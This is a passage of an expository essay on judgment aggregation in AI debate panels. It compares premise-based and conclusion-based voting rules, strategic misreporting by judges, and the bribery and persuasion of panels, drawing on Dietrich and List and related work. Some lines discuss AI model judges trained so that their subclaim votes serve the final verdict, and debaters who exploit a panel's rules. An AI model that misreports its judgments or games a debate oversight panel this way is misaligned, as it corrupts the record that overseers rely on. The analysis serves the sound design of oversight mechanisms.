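In the triage case z is 3, so nine judges need more than six votes, which means seven. No consistent judge accepts A, B and "not C" together, so each judge rejects at least one of them, and nine judges make at least nine rejections. If each proposition had at least seven supporters, there could be at most six rejections. Six votes would not be enough, because three judges could reject only A, three could reject only B, and three could accept the policy and both conditions. A, B and "not C" would then each have six supporters.

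If the panel also votes on the connection rule, z rises to 4, but a panel of nine still needs seven votes. Claims with more necessary subclaims need more agreement. With nine judges, four subclaims require eight votes, and eight subclaims require all nine. A panel of three already needs unanimity for two subclaims, so it could not rule on anything in the original triage case.

List and Pettit think that requiring wide agreement before acting would leave most groups in "a state of suspended animation". A debate panel cannot stay deadlocked, because training requires a winner. If a ruling takes seven votes out of nine, the panel accepts the policy when at least seven judges support it, rejects it when at most two do, and is deadlocked otherwise. The side that does not bear the burden of proof wins every deadlock, so it has to convince only three judges.

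The designer could instead split the reward equally after a deadlock. The reward would then not reflect which side argued better on the claims that divide the judges, and a debater about to lose would gain by causing a deadlock.

Letting one side win deadlocks can also bring the contradiction back. Suppose seven judges accept A, seven accept B, and five accept both. The panel accepts both conditions, but the policy gets only five votes, too few for a ruling. If the opponent then wins by default, the panel rejects a policy that most of its members accept, even though it has accepted both conditions.

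List and Pettit describe a remedy in which the panel accepts whatever follows from its other rulings, even without the required votes. Like the premise-based rule, this gives up systematicity. It would do little harm on a panel of nine, where each subclaim needs seven votes. Any two groups of seven judges share at least five members, so the panel could never adopt a policy that most judges reject. A panel of fifteen needs eleven votes for each subclaim, and two groups of eleven may share only seven members, so the policy could pass with eight judges against it.

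For a conjunctive claim, a designer can avoid deadlocks by setting a higher bar for acceptance than for rejection, while still counting the votes on each proposition separately. But Nehring and Puppe (2007) show in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* that this leaves very little choice of rule. They assume that extra support never hurts a proposition and that every consistent outcome is possible. If the judges also count equally, the only such rule accepts a subclaim or the top claim when every judge accepts it, and otherwise rejects it. The rulings are consistent because the judges all accept the top claim exactly when they all accept every subclaim.

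This rule is severe for a debate because one stubborn judge can make the opponent win, and a larger panel is more likely to include such a judge. For a disjunctive claim, the roles reverse, and the proponent wins by convincing one judge of one subclaim. Nehring and Puppe prove that if the claim mixes the two forms, as in "A and either B or D", the only remaining rule is a dictatorship.

Dietrich and List found a similar pattern for a government deciding whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether such weapons call for action, and whether to act. The only quotas that always gave complete and consistent rulings required every minister to agree that the weapons existed, but only one minister to approve action. They called this "a questionable aggregation rule".

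### Panels whose views line up

Majority voting causes no trouble if the awkward profiles never occur. List identified a simple condition that rules them out, which he calls unidimensional alignment. A panel satisfies it if the judges can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. Here is a panel of five, arranged from the judge most favorable to the triage policy to the least favorable:

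| | V | W | X | Y | Z | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: saves more lives | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject | accept, 4 to 1 |
| B: treats patients fairly | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject, 3 to 2 |
| C: adopt the policy | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject, 3 to 2 |

The majority rulings are the same as those of X, the judge in the middle. This always happens with an odd panel, because a majority that extends from one end of the line must include the middle judge. X's rulings are consistent, so the panel's are too. List also proved that on such profiles majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives consistent, complete rulings.

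No way of lining up the three triage judges can work, because the one in the middle would have to agree with the majority on everything. Judge 1 disagrees with the majority about the policy, judge 2 about fairness and judge 3 about lives.

In List's interpretation, the judges can disagree as much as they like, provided that their disagreement runs along a single dimension, such as from liberal to conservative, and each proposition, including the top claim, has a point on that dimension where acceptance turns into rejection. Suppose the five judges stood in order from those most convinced about lives to those most convinced about fairness, so that V, W and X accepted A while X, Y and Z accepted B. Each subclaim would have such a point, but the policy would not, because only X would accept it and the judges on both sides of X would reject it. Both subclaims would pass 3 to 2, and the policy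 would fail 4 to 1.

There is little evidence that discussion would line judges up in this way. List and Pettit suggested that deliberation might bring a group's views close enough together to avoid the paradox, but they gave no measurements and cited Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization as a reason for doubt. Judges who polarize can still line up, because they can move further apart along a single dimension. Alignment depends on whether discussion gives them the same dimension, and testing that requires votes on several connected propositions. The panels of Carro and colleagues voted on a single choice between two statements, where judges line up automatically, with one statement's supporters on the left and the other's on the right.

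Debate may also work against alignment. Under the conclusion-based rule, an opponent gains by giving different judges different doubts, and this kind of disagreement does not fit on a line. A designer could choose judges who tend to think along the same dimension, but would then lose some of the variety that made a panel attractive.

When a panel of odd size is aligned, it never deadlocks, and the debater who convinces the middle judge wins. When it isn't aligned, the majority rulings may still be consistent, because List's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If they conflict, the designer needs another rule, which then determines the winner.

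### Choosing the closest consistent outcome

Computer scientists developed distance-based rules to combine conflicting databases and expert opinions. Under these rules, the panel chooses the consistent set of rulings closest to the judges' views overall. A common measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the propositions on which two sets of rulings differ. If majority voting already gives a consistent result, minimizing the sum of these distances selects the same result.

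The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies this method to a court with the same pattern of votes as the triage panel. Only four sets of rulings satisfy the connection rule:

| Panel's rulings | Distance from judge 1 | Distance from judge 2 | Distance from judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A, accept B, adopt | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept A, reject B, do not adopt | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
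| Reject A, accept B, do not adopt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reject A, reject B, do not adopt | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three outcomes tie, and each is one judge's view. The inconsistent majority rulings would have a total distance of only 3, but the connection rule excludes them. Minimizing the largest distance from any judge doesn't help either, because the same three outcomes tie again at 2.

The tie-breaking method therefore decides the debate. If the panel picks one of the three at random, the opponent wins two times in three. The opponent always wins if the panel follows the majority on the top claim, and the proponent always wins if it follows the majorities on the subclaims. The rule avoids the contradiction only by moving the choice between premises and conclusion into the tie-break.

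Ties are less common when the majorities differ in size, because overturning a majority adds its margin to the total distance. Suppose nine judges accept A by 7 to 2, accept B by 5 to 4, and reject the policy by 6 to 3. Overturning the ruling on B adds 1, overturning the verdict on the policy adds 3, and overturning the ruling on A adds 5. The panel therefore overturns its ruling on B (fairness), and the opponent wins. If each condition had passed 6 to 3 and the policy had failed 5 to 4, the panel would have overturned the verdict on the policy and the proponent would have won.

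Nehring and Pivato (2013), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, defend the similar principle that smaller supermajorities should yield to larger ones. This helps a group choose which premise to give up, a question Pettit's third way out left open. The principle doesn't help with the triage table, because all the majorities there are 2 to 1.

Duddy and Piggins pointed out in 2012 that Hamming distance can also count one disagreement twice. If two judges both think a policy fair but disagree about its effect on lives, they also disagree about adopting it, and the measure counts both differences. Duddy and Piggins proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one judge's view into the other's. This breaks the tie in the triage panel. Adopting the policy is one change away from judge 2's view and one from judge 3's, for a total of 2, while the other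 outcomes have totals of 3, 3 and 4. The proponent wins, as under the premise-based rule.

The tie in the table thus depends on giving the top claim the same weight as each subclaim. If a disagreement about the top claim has weight w and a disagreement about a subclaim has weight 1, adopting the policy has a total distance of 2 + 2w, and the two nearest ways of rejecting it each have a total of 3 + w. The proponent wins if w is less than 1, and the opponent wins if w is greater than 1. A designer who sets this weight is choosing between the premise-based and conclusion-based verdicts for the triage panel, even if the formula makes the choice look technical.

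These rules also take a lot of work, because they need every judge's ruling on every leaf. Finding the closest outcome can take too much computing when there are many connected propositions. One shortcut considers only the sets of rulings that the judges submitted and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the rest, but on the triage panel the three judges' sets tie again. A judge may also be able to shift the panel's rulings toward her own views by misreporting some of them. Dietrich and List showed in another 2007 article that the only rules that prevent this are those that satisfy independence and never count extra support against a proposition, and distance-based rules don't satisfy independence.

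## Which rule gives judges more reason to vote insincerely?

The premise-based rule does, as the triage table shows. Judge 3 believes that the policy is fair (B) but not that it would save more lives (A), so she thinks the hospital should not adopt it. If all three judges vote sincerely, A and B both pass 2 to 1 and the hospital adopts the policy. If judge 3 instead votes against B, even though she believes it, B fails 2 to 1 and the hospital does not adopt the policy, which is the verdict she thinks is right. Judge 2 alone could get the same result by voting insincerely against A.

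Under the conclusion-based rule, neither has any reason to vote insincerely. Their sincere votes already count against the policy, and a vote for it could only help the side they think is wrong. Judge 1 loses 2 to 1, but she couldn't change that by voting differently.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) developed a general theory of such cases. They distinguish a judge's opportunity to change a ruling by misreporting from the incentive to do so. The opportunity depends only on the voting rule, while the incentive also depends on what the judge wants.

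### Opportunities to misreport

A judge has an opportunity to manipulate if the panel's ruling on some proposition differs from her own view and she could make it match by submitting a different ballot, with the other ballots unchanged. Her false ballot must be consistent. Judge 3 can meet this requirement by rejecting A, B and the policy, though that isn't her view. A rule is non-manipulable if no judge has such an opportunity on any proposition in any profile.

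Dietrich and List first proved that a rule defined for every possible profile is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never makes the panel stop accepting it.

One half of the proof starts with a rule that satisfies independence and monotonicity, and a judge who disagrees with the panel's ruling on some proposition. By independence, changing her votes on other propositions doesn't affect that ruling. Changing her vote on this proposition only adds support for the ruling, and by monotonicity that cannot overturn it.

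For the other half, we suppose that independence fails. Then there are two profiles with the same votes on a proposition but different rulings on it. We replace the ballots in the first profile with those in the second, one judge at a time. At some step the ruling flips, even though the judge whose ballot changed takes the same view of the proposition on both ballots. One of that judge's two ballots therefore leads to a ruling against that view, and a judge who sincerely held that ballot would gain by submitting the other one. If monotonicity fails, a judge can sometimes overturn a ruling by pretending to agree with it.

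The theorem also applies to any selection of propositions. The premise-based rule takes a simple majority vote on each subclaim, so no judge can manipulate the rulings on A or B. It violates independence only for the top claim, which is where judge 3 can manipulate the ruling. The conclusion-based rule satisfies both conditions because it takes a single majority vote, only on the top claim.

Dietrich and List proved that, for conjunctive and disjunctive claims, only a dictatorship can settle the subclaims as well and leave judges no opportunity to manipulate the outcome by voting insincerely. The proof requires that the rule always give complete and consistent rulings and that it be responsive, meaning that it accepts each proposition in at least one profile and rejects it in at least one other. The result is a counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, under which every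 voting method that can elect any of three or more candidates is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting.

In this theorem, the judges also vote on the connection rule, which affects how far the theorem applies to debate. If the parties fix the connection rule in advance, a conjunctive claim has a voting rule that is neither manipulable nor a dictatorship. Under this rule, which Nehring and Puppe identified, the panel accepts a subclaim or the top claim only if every judge does. A judge who rejects a claim can block it by voting sincerely, and a judge who accepts it cannot remove another judge's objection.

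If the judges can dispute the connection rule, this unanimity rule can produce a contradiction. Suppose judge 1 thinks the policy meets both conditions but the hospital still should not adopt it, so she rejects the connection rule. The other two judges accept the connection rule, but think the policy is unfair and the hospital should not adopt it. None of the three claims (that the policy is fair, that the hospital should adopt it, and the connection rule) has unanimous support, so the panel rejects them all. But if the policy is unfair and the hospital should not adopt it, then "C if and only if A and B" is true in standard logic, so the panel's three rejections are inconsistent.

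A newer theorem also covers fixed connection rules. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, showed that no non-manipulable rule can work for every profile, give consistent rulings on everything, treat the judges equally and also be neutral between two competing views. A rule is neutral in this sense if, when the panel splits between two complete sets of rulings, the result depends only on who supports each set. The unanimity rule is not neutral, because one judge can defeat eight who accept everything by rejecting everything, but cannot defeat eight who reject everything by accepting everything.

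So a panel that favors neither side has to leave some questions open or accept that judges can sometimes manipulate its rulings. The conclusion-based rule leaves the subclaims open. Supermajority rules that count each proposition separately can't be manipulated either, but they can end in deadlock.

Judges can also have reason to answer insincerely when they report numbers. If a panel averages its judges' scores for fairness, a judge who finds the average too high can pull it down by reporting a lower score than she believes. She can't lower the median, or middle score, this way, because lowering a score that is already below the median doesn't change the median. But medians can be inconsistent with each other, just as majorities can. In an example from the 2026 article, three experts agree that a country's GDP equals its output per worker times its number of workers. Their median estimates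 of 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while their median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion.

### What the judges want

Whether judge 3 votes insincerely depends on what she cares about. Dietrich and List call a judge outcome-oriented if she cares only whether the panel's verdict on the top claim matches her own, and reason-oriented if she cares only whether the panel's rulings on the subclaims match hers.

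If all the judges are reason-oriented, the premise-based rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no judge can do better by voting insincerely, whatever the others do. A reason-oriented judge 3 would not vote against B, because that would make the panel wrong about fairness and gain her nothing she cares about. The conclusion-based rule is strategy-proof for both kinds of judge.

Dietrich and List treat it as an empirical question whether more people care about reasons or about outcomes. They note that supporters of deliberative democracy often expect people to care about reasons when they deliberate, while economists usually expect them to care about outcomes. Caring about the reasons makes sense if the rulings on them have effects of their own, such as setting precedents. Judges on a debate panel might care about the reasons if they know that people will reuse their rulings. But a doctor judging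 a triage policy for her own hospital probably cares more about whether the hospital adopts it.

When the judges are AI models, the designer has some control over their motives through training. Scoring a model on each subclaim ruling rewards it for getting each one right. If training scores it only on the panel's final verdict, its subclaim votes become a means of producing that verdict.

The guarantee for the conclusion-based rule assumes that each judge wants the panel to agree with her. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to conclude otherwise, because agreement would raise her taxes. The conclusion-based rule gives a judge like this an obvious reason to lie, so designers have to deal with conflicts of interest when they choose the judges.

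### When every judge votes for the outcome

With outcome-oriented judges, the two rules lead to the same verdict. Under the premise-based rule, a judge who rejects a conjunctive claim can never do better than to vote against every subclaim, because each vote against a subclaim can only make the top claim harder to accept. For the same reason, a judge who accepts the top claim should vote for every subclaim. Game theorists call such a ballot a weakly dominant strategy, since it does at least as well as any other whatever the other judges do. On the triage panel it changes the votes as follows:

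| | Sincere votes on A and B | Votes that best serve her view of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accept, accept | accept, accept |
| Judge 2 | accept, reject | reject, reject |
| Judge 3 | reject, accept | reject, reject |
| Majority | accept, accept | reject, reject |
| Verdict | Adopt | Do not adopt |

A and B now each fail 2 to 1, the same result the panel would have reached by voting on the policy itself. Each vote on a subclaim has in effect become a vote on the top claim. Dietrich and List proved that this happens for every conjunctive or disjunctive claim, which surprised them because other writers had treated the two rules as opposites.

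Strategic voting can help either debater, depending on how the claim is decomposed. For a conjunctive claim, it can only turn acceptance into rejection, so it helps the opponent. In Pettit's time-clock example, which is disjunctive, it helps the proponent. The two workers who want the clock each vote for both reasons, so both reasons pass 2 to 1 and the workers introduce a clock that sincere voting would have rejected.

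One strategic judge is enough to change the verdict if a subclaim passes by a single vote, as in the triage case. If nine judges accept a subclaim 6 to 3, two of its supporters have to switch.

Strategic voting makes the panel's record less accurate, even when it leads to a better verdict. In the triage case, the record would show that the panel found the policy unfair and doubted that it would save more lives, though most of the judges believe the opposite on both points. Anyone who later used those rulings as premises, or trained a model on them to predict what people think, would be relying on insincere votes from two of the judges.

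### Judges who care about both

Most judges probably care somewhat about both the reasons and the outcome. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2018) compares three definitions of manipulation for such cases. A partial manipulation brings the panel into agreement with a judge on at least one proposition, even if she loses its agreement on others. A Hamming manipulation increases the number of propositions on which the panel agrees with her. A full manipulation brings the panel into agreement with her on at least one proposition without losing its agreement on any other.

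Dictatorship is required only if the rule must prevent partial manipulation, which is Dietrich and List's standard. For any set of connected propositions, Dokow and Falik found rules that treat the judges equally and prevent full manipulation. One such rule chooses the outcome with the smallest total Hamming distance from the judges' views.

Judge 3's vote against fairness is only a partial manipulation. The panel disagrees with her about lives whether or not she votes sincerely. Misreporting her view on fairness gets her the verdict she wants on the policy, but the panel then disagrees with her about fairness. She gains only if the verdict matters more to her than the ruling on fairness.

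The same argument works whenever the panel rules on one top claim and its subclaims. To change the verdict, a judge must flip at least one subclaim, and under majority voting her false vote can only flip a ruling she agreed with. A judge who gives every proposition equal weight therefore never gains by misreporting under the premise-based rule.

That protection disappears in a debate with more levels. Suppose that A depends on two smaller claims, A1 and A2, and that the panel accepts every claim. A judge who accepts A1 but rejects A2 also rejects A and C. If she has the deciding vote on A1, she can vote against it and make the panel reject A and C, as she does, though the panel will then also reject A1, which she accepts.

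A judge who cares about both the verdict and the subclaims takes a risk when she misreports. If judge 3 votes against fairness and the claim about lives would have failed anyway, she has made the panel wrong about fairness without changing the verdict. To avoid this, she needs to know how the others will vote. *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2019) showed that withholding a negligible amount of information about the other judges' votes can make the premise-based rule strategy-proof. Secret ballots are therefore a simple precaution. They cannot restrain a judge who cares only about the verdict, because voting against every subclaim is never worse for her, however the others vote.

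Even weaker standards of strategyproofness cannot always be met. Suppose a panel ranks four or more answers instead of ruling on a claim, and each judge wants the final ranking to differ from hers on as few pairs of answers as possible. Lederer (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that if the panel is large enough, any rule that follows the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking will sometimes let a judge gain by misreporting.

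### How hard it is to find a useful lie

A judge with an opportunity to manipulate still has to find a false ballot that works. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) proves that, under the premise-based rule, deciding whether a judge can gain by misreporting is NP-complete if she wants to minimize her Hamming distance from the panel's rulings. A computer can check a proposed ballot quickly but, unless P equals NP, no method can efficiently decide in every case whether a successful false ballot exists. By contrast, working out the panel's verdict from a given set of ballots is easy.

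The proof uses only three judges. The third has the deciding vote on a long list of subclaims. She can change the verdict to the one she wants only by casting votes that make a logical formula true, and the formula can be of any complexity. Finding such votes is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

The difficulty therefore depends on the number of subclaims and the complexity of the connection rule, not the number of judges. A judge has 8 possible ballots with three subclaims and 1,024 with ten, which a computer can check almost instantly. An outcome-oriented judge often doesn't need to search at all. If the connection rule is a logical AND, she accepts every subclaim to support the top claim or rejects every subclaim to oppose it, even if there are 243 leaves. The same two ballots are enough for any connection rule under which accepting another subclaim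 never counts against the top claim.

Debate designers also have good reasons to keep connection rules simple, since judges and debaters must be able to follow them. A rule too complex for a strategic judge to manipulate would probably confuse a sincere judge too. Endriss and colleagues themselves caution against relying on NP-completeness results for protection in practice, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and the cases a panel faces may be easy.

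### Misreporting and persuasion

All of these theorems are about whether judges will report their beliefs truthfully, taking those beliefs as given. A debater has no vote and wins by changing what the judges believe. Suppose the triage panel uses the conclusion-based rule and the proponent persuades judge 2 that the policy is fair. She now accepts the policy, which passes 2 to 1. The debater has changed the verdict even though the rule is non-manipulable and every judge voted sincerely.

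No rule that responds to the judges' beliefs can stop a debater from changing the verdict by changing those beliefs. If the panel would accept the top claim under one set of judgments and reject it under another, anyone who can move the judges from the first set to the second can change the verdict. A rule that ignored the judges would be immune, but it would make the debate pointless. Dietrich and List's conclusion that the conclusion-based rule is less open to manipulation applies to manipulation by judges, so it does not establish that the rule is harder for a debater to exploit. For example, an opponent who gives two judges a different doubt each does not rely on a failure of independence or monotonicity.

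*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how much an outsider can influence a simple majority vote on one question, even when the voters are sincere and the information they receive is always true. In its example, a politician wants three voters to approve a proposal. There are three equally likely situations, and in each one a different voter would gain 1.1 from the proposal while the other two would lose 1 each. With no further information, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three vote no. If they knew which situation held, the two losers would vote it down.

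The politician instead arranges a test that rules out only one of the two situations that do not hold. This identifies one certain loser and leaves the other two voters with an even chance of winning 1.1 or losing 1. Each of those two expects to gain 0.05, so the proposal passes 2 to 1. This happens whichever situation holds, though the majority is not always the same two voters. All three voters are worse off on average than if the politician had told them nothing.

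These voters are deciding what benefits them, whereas a debate panel is judging whether a claim is right. The politician also faces no opposition. An opponent who revealed which situation held would restore the two votes against the proposal. Debate should provide this kind of correction, but it depends on the opponent knowing the answer and getting it across, not on the voting rule.

A debater can also persuade a judge to misreport her views. Under the premise-based rule, the opponent only has to point out to judge 3 that a vote against fairness would stop a policy she already thinks is wrong, without changing her mind about anything. If such reminders work, training will reinforce them. They would achieve nothing under the conclusion-based rule, because she is already voting against the policy.

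### Hiding the top claim or splitting the panel

A judge cannot vote to get a particular outcome if she does not know what her vote will decide. A designer could therefore show the panel only the disputed subclaim and hide the top claim and the connection rule. This works well in some recursive debates, where a judge can decide, for example, whether 91 is prime without knowing that the debate is about how many primes there are below 100. It is a poor fit for the triage debate, because a judge can hardly decide whether a policy is fair without learning which policy it is, and she can then guess what her answer will lead to.

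The opponent of a conjunctive claim will also have a reason to break the secrecy, since outcome voting can only turn acceptance into rejection, as will the proponent of a disjunctive claim, where the effect is reversed. The designer would have to screen the arguments for hints. Some would be hard to catch, since Holland and colleagues showed that debaters can pass on extra information through small shifts in the probabilities they state.

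Even if the top claim stays secret, the judges can no longer notice that the connection rule is wrong or that the debaters have left out a condition. They may also judge the subclaim less well, because how much unfairness a hospital should tolerate could depend on how many lives are at stake. And the panel can no longer use a unanimous vote on the top claim to override its subclaim rulings. In the triage case, hiding the top claim would produce sincere votes on fairness and lives, and the hospital would adopt a policy that two of the three judges would have rejected. Sincere voting does not show whether that verdict is better than the one the majority would have reached.

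Giving each subclaim to a separate panel can strengthen the motive to misreport if the judges know the top claim and have opinions about all of it. Suppose that ethicists rule only on fairness, and one of them thinks the policy is fair but would cause deaths. On a single panel, she could express that doubt honestly by voting against A. On the ethics panel, she has no vote on A, so her only way to stop the policy is to vote that it is unfair.

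Specialist panels work better when each judge has no firm opinion outside her own subject and trusts the other panel. An ethicist who lets the statisticians decide how a policy affects lives has no reason to block the policy if she considers it fair. But the designer then has to find judges who will defer to one another, and the ethicists will not be looking for the statisticians' mistakes.

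## How many votes must a debater change under each rule?

One way to compare the two rules is to count how many votes a debater must change to win. For a conjunctive claim, the proponent never needs to change more votes under the premise-based rule than under the conclusion-based rule, and the opponent never needs to change more under the conclusion-based rule. Which rule is harder to exploit therefore depends on whether the proponent or the opponent is trying to exploit it.

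If a majority of judges accept a conjunctive claim, that same majority accepts each of its subclaims. The premise-based rule therefore accepts every profile of rulings that the conclusion-based rule accepts.

Any set of changed votes that wins for the proponent under the conclusion-based rule also wins under the premise-based rule, where fewer changes may be enough. For the opponent, any set that wins under the premise-based rule also wins under the conclusion-based rule, because changes that defeat a subclaim also leave the top claim without a majority. This follows from the definitions of the two rules and is not a published theorem. It holds for any panel with an odd number of judges and for any number of subclaims.

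### The counts for a conjunctive claim

Let m be the size of a bare majority, which is 3 on a panel of five. Let s be the number of judges who accept a particular subclaim, and t the number who accept every subclaim.

| | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent, to defeat the claim | s − m + 1 judges, where s is the smallest support for any subclaim; all of them must drop that subclaim | t − m + 1 judges; each can drop any subclaim |
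| Proponent, to establish the claim | m − s more supporters for every subclaim that lacks a majority | m − t judges; each must accept every subclaim she now rejects |

A result of zero or less means that the debater is already winning.

Suppose the triage policy has a third condition, that the hospital can afford it (D), and a panel of five reaches these views:

| | A: saves more lives | B: treats patients fairly | D: affordable | C: adopt the policy |
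|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Judge 2 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Judge 3 | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Judge 4 | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Judge 5 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Majority | accept, 4 to 1 | accept, 4 to 1 | accept, 4 to 1 | reject, 3 to 2 |

Under the premise-based rule, the hospital adopts the policy. To reverse that, the opponent must change two votes on the same subclaim, because 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. If the opponent instead persuades judge 1 that the policy would not save more lives and judge 2 that it is unfair, those two subclaims still pass 3 to 2, and the hospital adopts a policy that all five judges reject.

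Under the conclusion-based rule, the hospital turns the policy down, but the proponent can reverse that with one change, by answering the single objection of judge 3, 4 or 5.

The counts of two and one apply to different debaters, so they don't show that the premise-based rule is more secure. Under the premise-based rule, the proponent has already won, and the opponent must change two votes to win. Under the conclusion-based rule, the opponent has already won, and the proponent must change one.

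Even when the two rules give the same verdict, it can be easier to overturn under one than the other. Suppose five judges on a panel of nine accept all four subclaims, and each of the other four judges rejects a different one. Every subclaim passes 8 to 1 and the top claim passes 5 to 4, so both rules accept it. The opponent can overturn the conclusion-based verdict by persuading one of the five supporters to reject any subclaim, but overturning the premise-based verdict requires persuading four judges to reject the same subclaim. The difference between the two counts is the number of judges who accept the least popular subclaim but reject the top claim, which is three in this example.

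The proponent can also need to change more votes under one rule than the other. Suppose two judges on a panel of five accept only that the policy saves more lives, and the other three accept only that it is fair. The policy fails under both rules. To win under the premise-based rule, the proponent needs one more judge to accept that the policy saves more lives. Under the conclusion-based rule, the proponent needs to persuade three judges, because none yet accepts the policy.

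A changed vote may correct a mistake. If the policy really is unfair, it is good that an opponent can defeat it by persuading one judge of this. The counts measure exploitability only when the debater who needs the votes is wrong. For conjunctive claims, the premise-based rule makes it easier for a dishonest proponent to get a false claim accepted, and the conclusion-based rule makes it easier for a dishonest opponent to get a true claim rejected.

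### Disjunctive and mixed claims

If the top claim needs only one of its subclaims, the conclusion-based rule favors the debater arguing for it, and the premise-based rule favors the debater arguing against it. A majority for any one subclaim is also a majority for the top claim, so the conclusion-based rule accepts everything that the premise-based rule accepts. In Pettit's time-clock example, someone arguing for the clock needs one more vote for either reason under the premise-based rule, but none under the conclusion-based rule.

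To defeat a disjunctive claim under the conclusion-based rule, the opponent must persuade enough judges to give up every subclaim they accept. Under the premise-based rule, the opponent only has to keep each subclaim short of a majority, and can do so by changing different judges' votes on different subclaims.

Claims that mix the two forms follow neither pattern. Suppose the hospital should adopt the policy if it saves more lives and is either fair or temporary. If no judge thinks it is temporary and the votes on lives and fairness match the triage table, the premise-based rule accepts the policy and the conclusion-based rule rejects it. Suppose instead that all three judges agree the policy saves more lives. One thinks it is fair but not temporary, another thinks it is temporary but not fair, and the third thinks it is neither. The judges then reject both fairness and temporariness 2 to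 1, so the premise-based rule rejects the policy, while the conclusion-based rule accepts it because two judges do.

A rule can also favor either debater when a claim needs a certain number of its subclaims to hold. In the earlier example of a claim that needs three of its five subclaims, the premise-based rule accepted a claim that all three judges rejected. If every judge reversed every ruling, the rule would reject a claim that all three accepted. For such claims, a designer cannot tell which debater a rule favors without knowing something about the likely profiles.

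### What the theory of bribery adds

Computer scientists who study voting use "bribery" to mean any outside influence on ballots, so most of their bribery models also apply to persuasion. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) traces this research to a 2006 paper in which Faliszewski and colleagues asked whether changing a limited number of votes could make a preferred candidate win an election. Baumeister, Erdélyi and Rothe extended the question to judgment aggregation in 2011.

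In *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues extended that work and distinguished several tasks. In bribery, the outsider may rewrite all the rulings of up to k judges. In microbribery, the outsider may change up to k single votes on premises, and each judge's conclusions adjust to fit. Microbribery is closer to debate, where a debater changes a judge's mind about fairness and her view of the policy follows. Each task has an ordinary version, in which the outsider wants the panel's rulings to match a desired list on more propositions than before, and an exact version, in which the panel must accept the whole list.

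The two ways of counting can give different totals. Suppose two judges on a panel of five accept only A, two accept only B, and the fifth accepts neither. Under the premise-based rule, the proponent can win by persuading the fifth judge to accept both subclaims, which counts as one bribe or two microbribes.

All four tasks are NP-complete under the premise-based rule. The survey *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Rothe and Selker, 2017) credits this result to a 2015 article by Baumeister and others. Baumeister and colleagues proved that bribery and both kinds of microbribery remain NP-complete with only three judges. As with misreporting, the difficulty comes from the logic that connects the propositions, not from the number of judges.

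A debater arguing over one conjunctive claim avoids most of that difficulty. The proponent needs the panel to accept every premise, and Baumeister and colleagues showed that exact microbribery is easy when the desired list contains all the premises. The opponent needs only one premise to fail, so it can count the votes it would have to change for each premise and target the one that requires the fewest.

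The proponent still faces a hard problem if it wants to win over as few judges as possible instead of changing as few votes as possible. If many subclaims lack a majority, it has to find a small group of judges whose changed votes would give every subclaim a majority. Christian and colleagues introduced this "optimal lobbying" problem in 2007 for referendums on several issues, and showed that it probably has no efficient general solution even when the number of voters to influence is small. But a panel of nine contains only 512 possible groups of judges, so a computer could try them all.

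Bribery is harder in theory under distance-based rules. de Haan (2016) studied the rule that minimizes total Hamming distance in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, and showed that even checking whether a proposed bribe would work can require solving an NP-complete problem. Conati, Niskanen and colleagues found the same level of difficulty for four other rules in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*.

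That is weak protection for a debate panel because, as de Haan stresses, these results too concern only the worst case. Conati and colleagues later wrote a program that searches for successful bribes under all five rules, and tested it on standard voting datasets. With their improved search methods, it solved more cases than a basic search did.

### When some votes cost more than others

The counts so far treat every vote as equally hard to change, which is unrealistic. A judge who has studied triage for twenty years may not change their vote on fairness whatever the debaters say, while another may have been undecided until just before voting.

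Some votes may be harder to change than others, which can reverse the comparison in the five-judge example. The proponent needs to change only one vote to overturn the conclusion-based verdict, but there are just three votes to choose from, and each is a judge's only objection. The opponent needs to change two votes to overturn the premise-based verdict, but can choose any of the three subclaims and any two of its four supporters, which gives 18 combinations. If two supporters of fairness are wavering and the three objectors are firm, changing two votes may well be easier than changing one.

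The rule that is easier for each debater stays the same even if some votes are harder to change than others. The set of changes that wins for the proponent with the least effort under the conclusion-based rule also wins under the premise-based rule, so the proponent never needs more effort under the premise-based rule. By the same reasoning, the opponent never needs more effort under the conclusion-based rule. Both results hold even if some judges are impossible to persuade, as in the model of Conati and colleagues, where the outsider can influence only judges from a given "corrupt" group.

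When the candidate with the most votes wins, choosing which voters to bribe is computationally easy even if each voter has a different price, according to *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025). Under the Borda count, in which voters rank the candidates and each position earns points, it is computationally hard even if every bribe costs the same.

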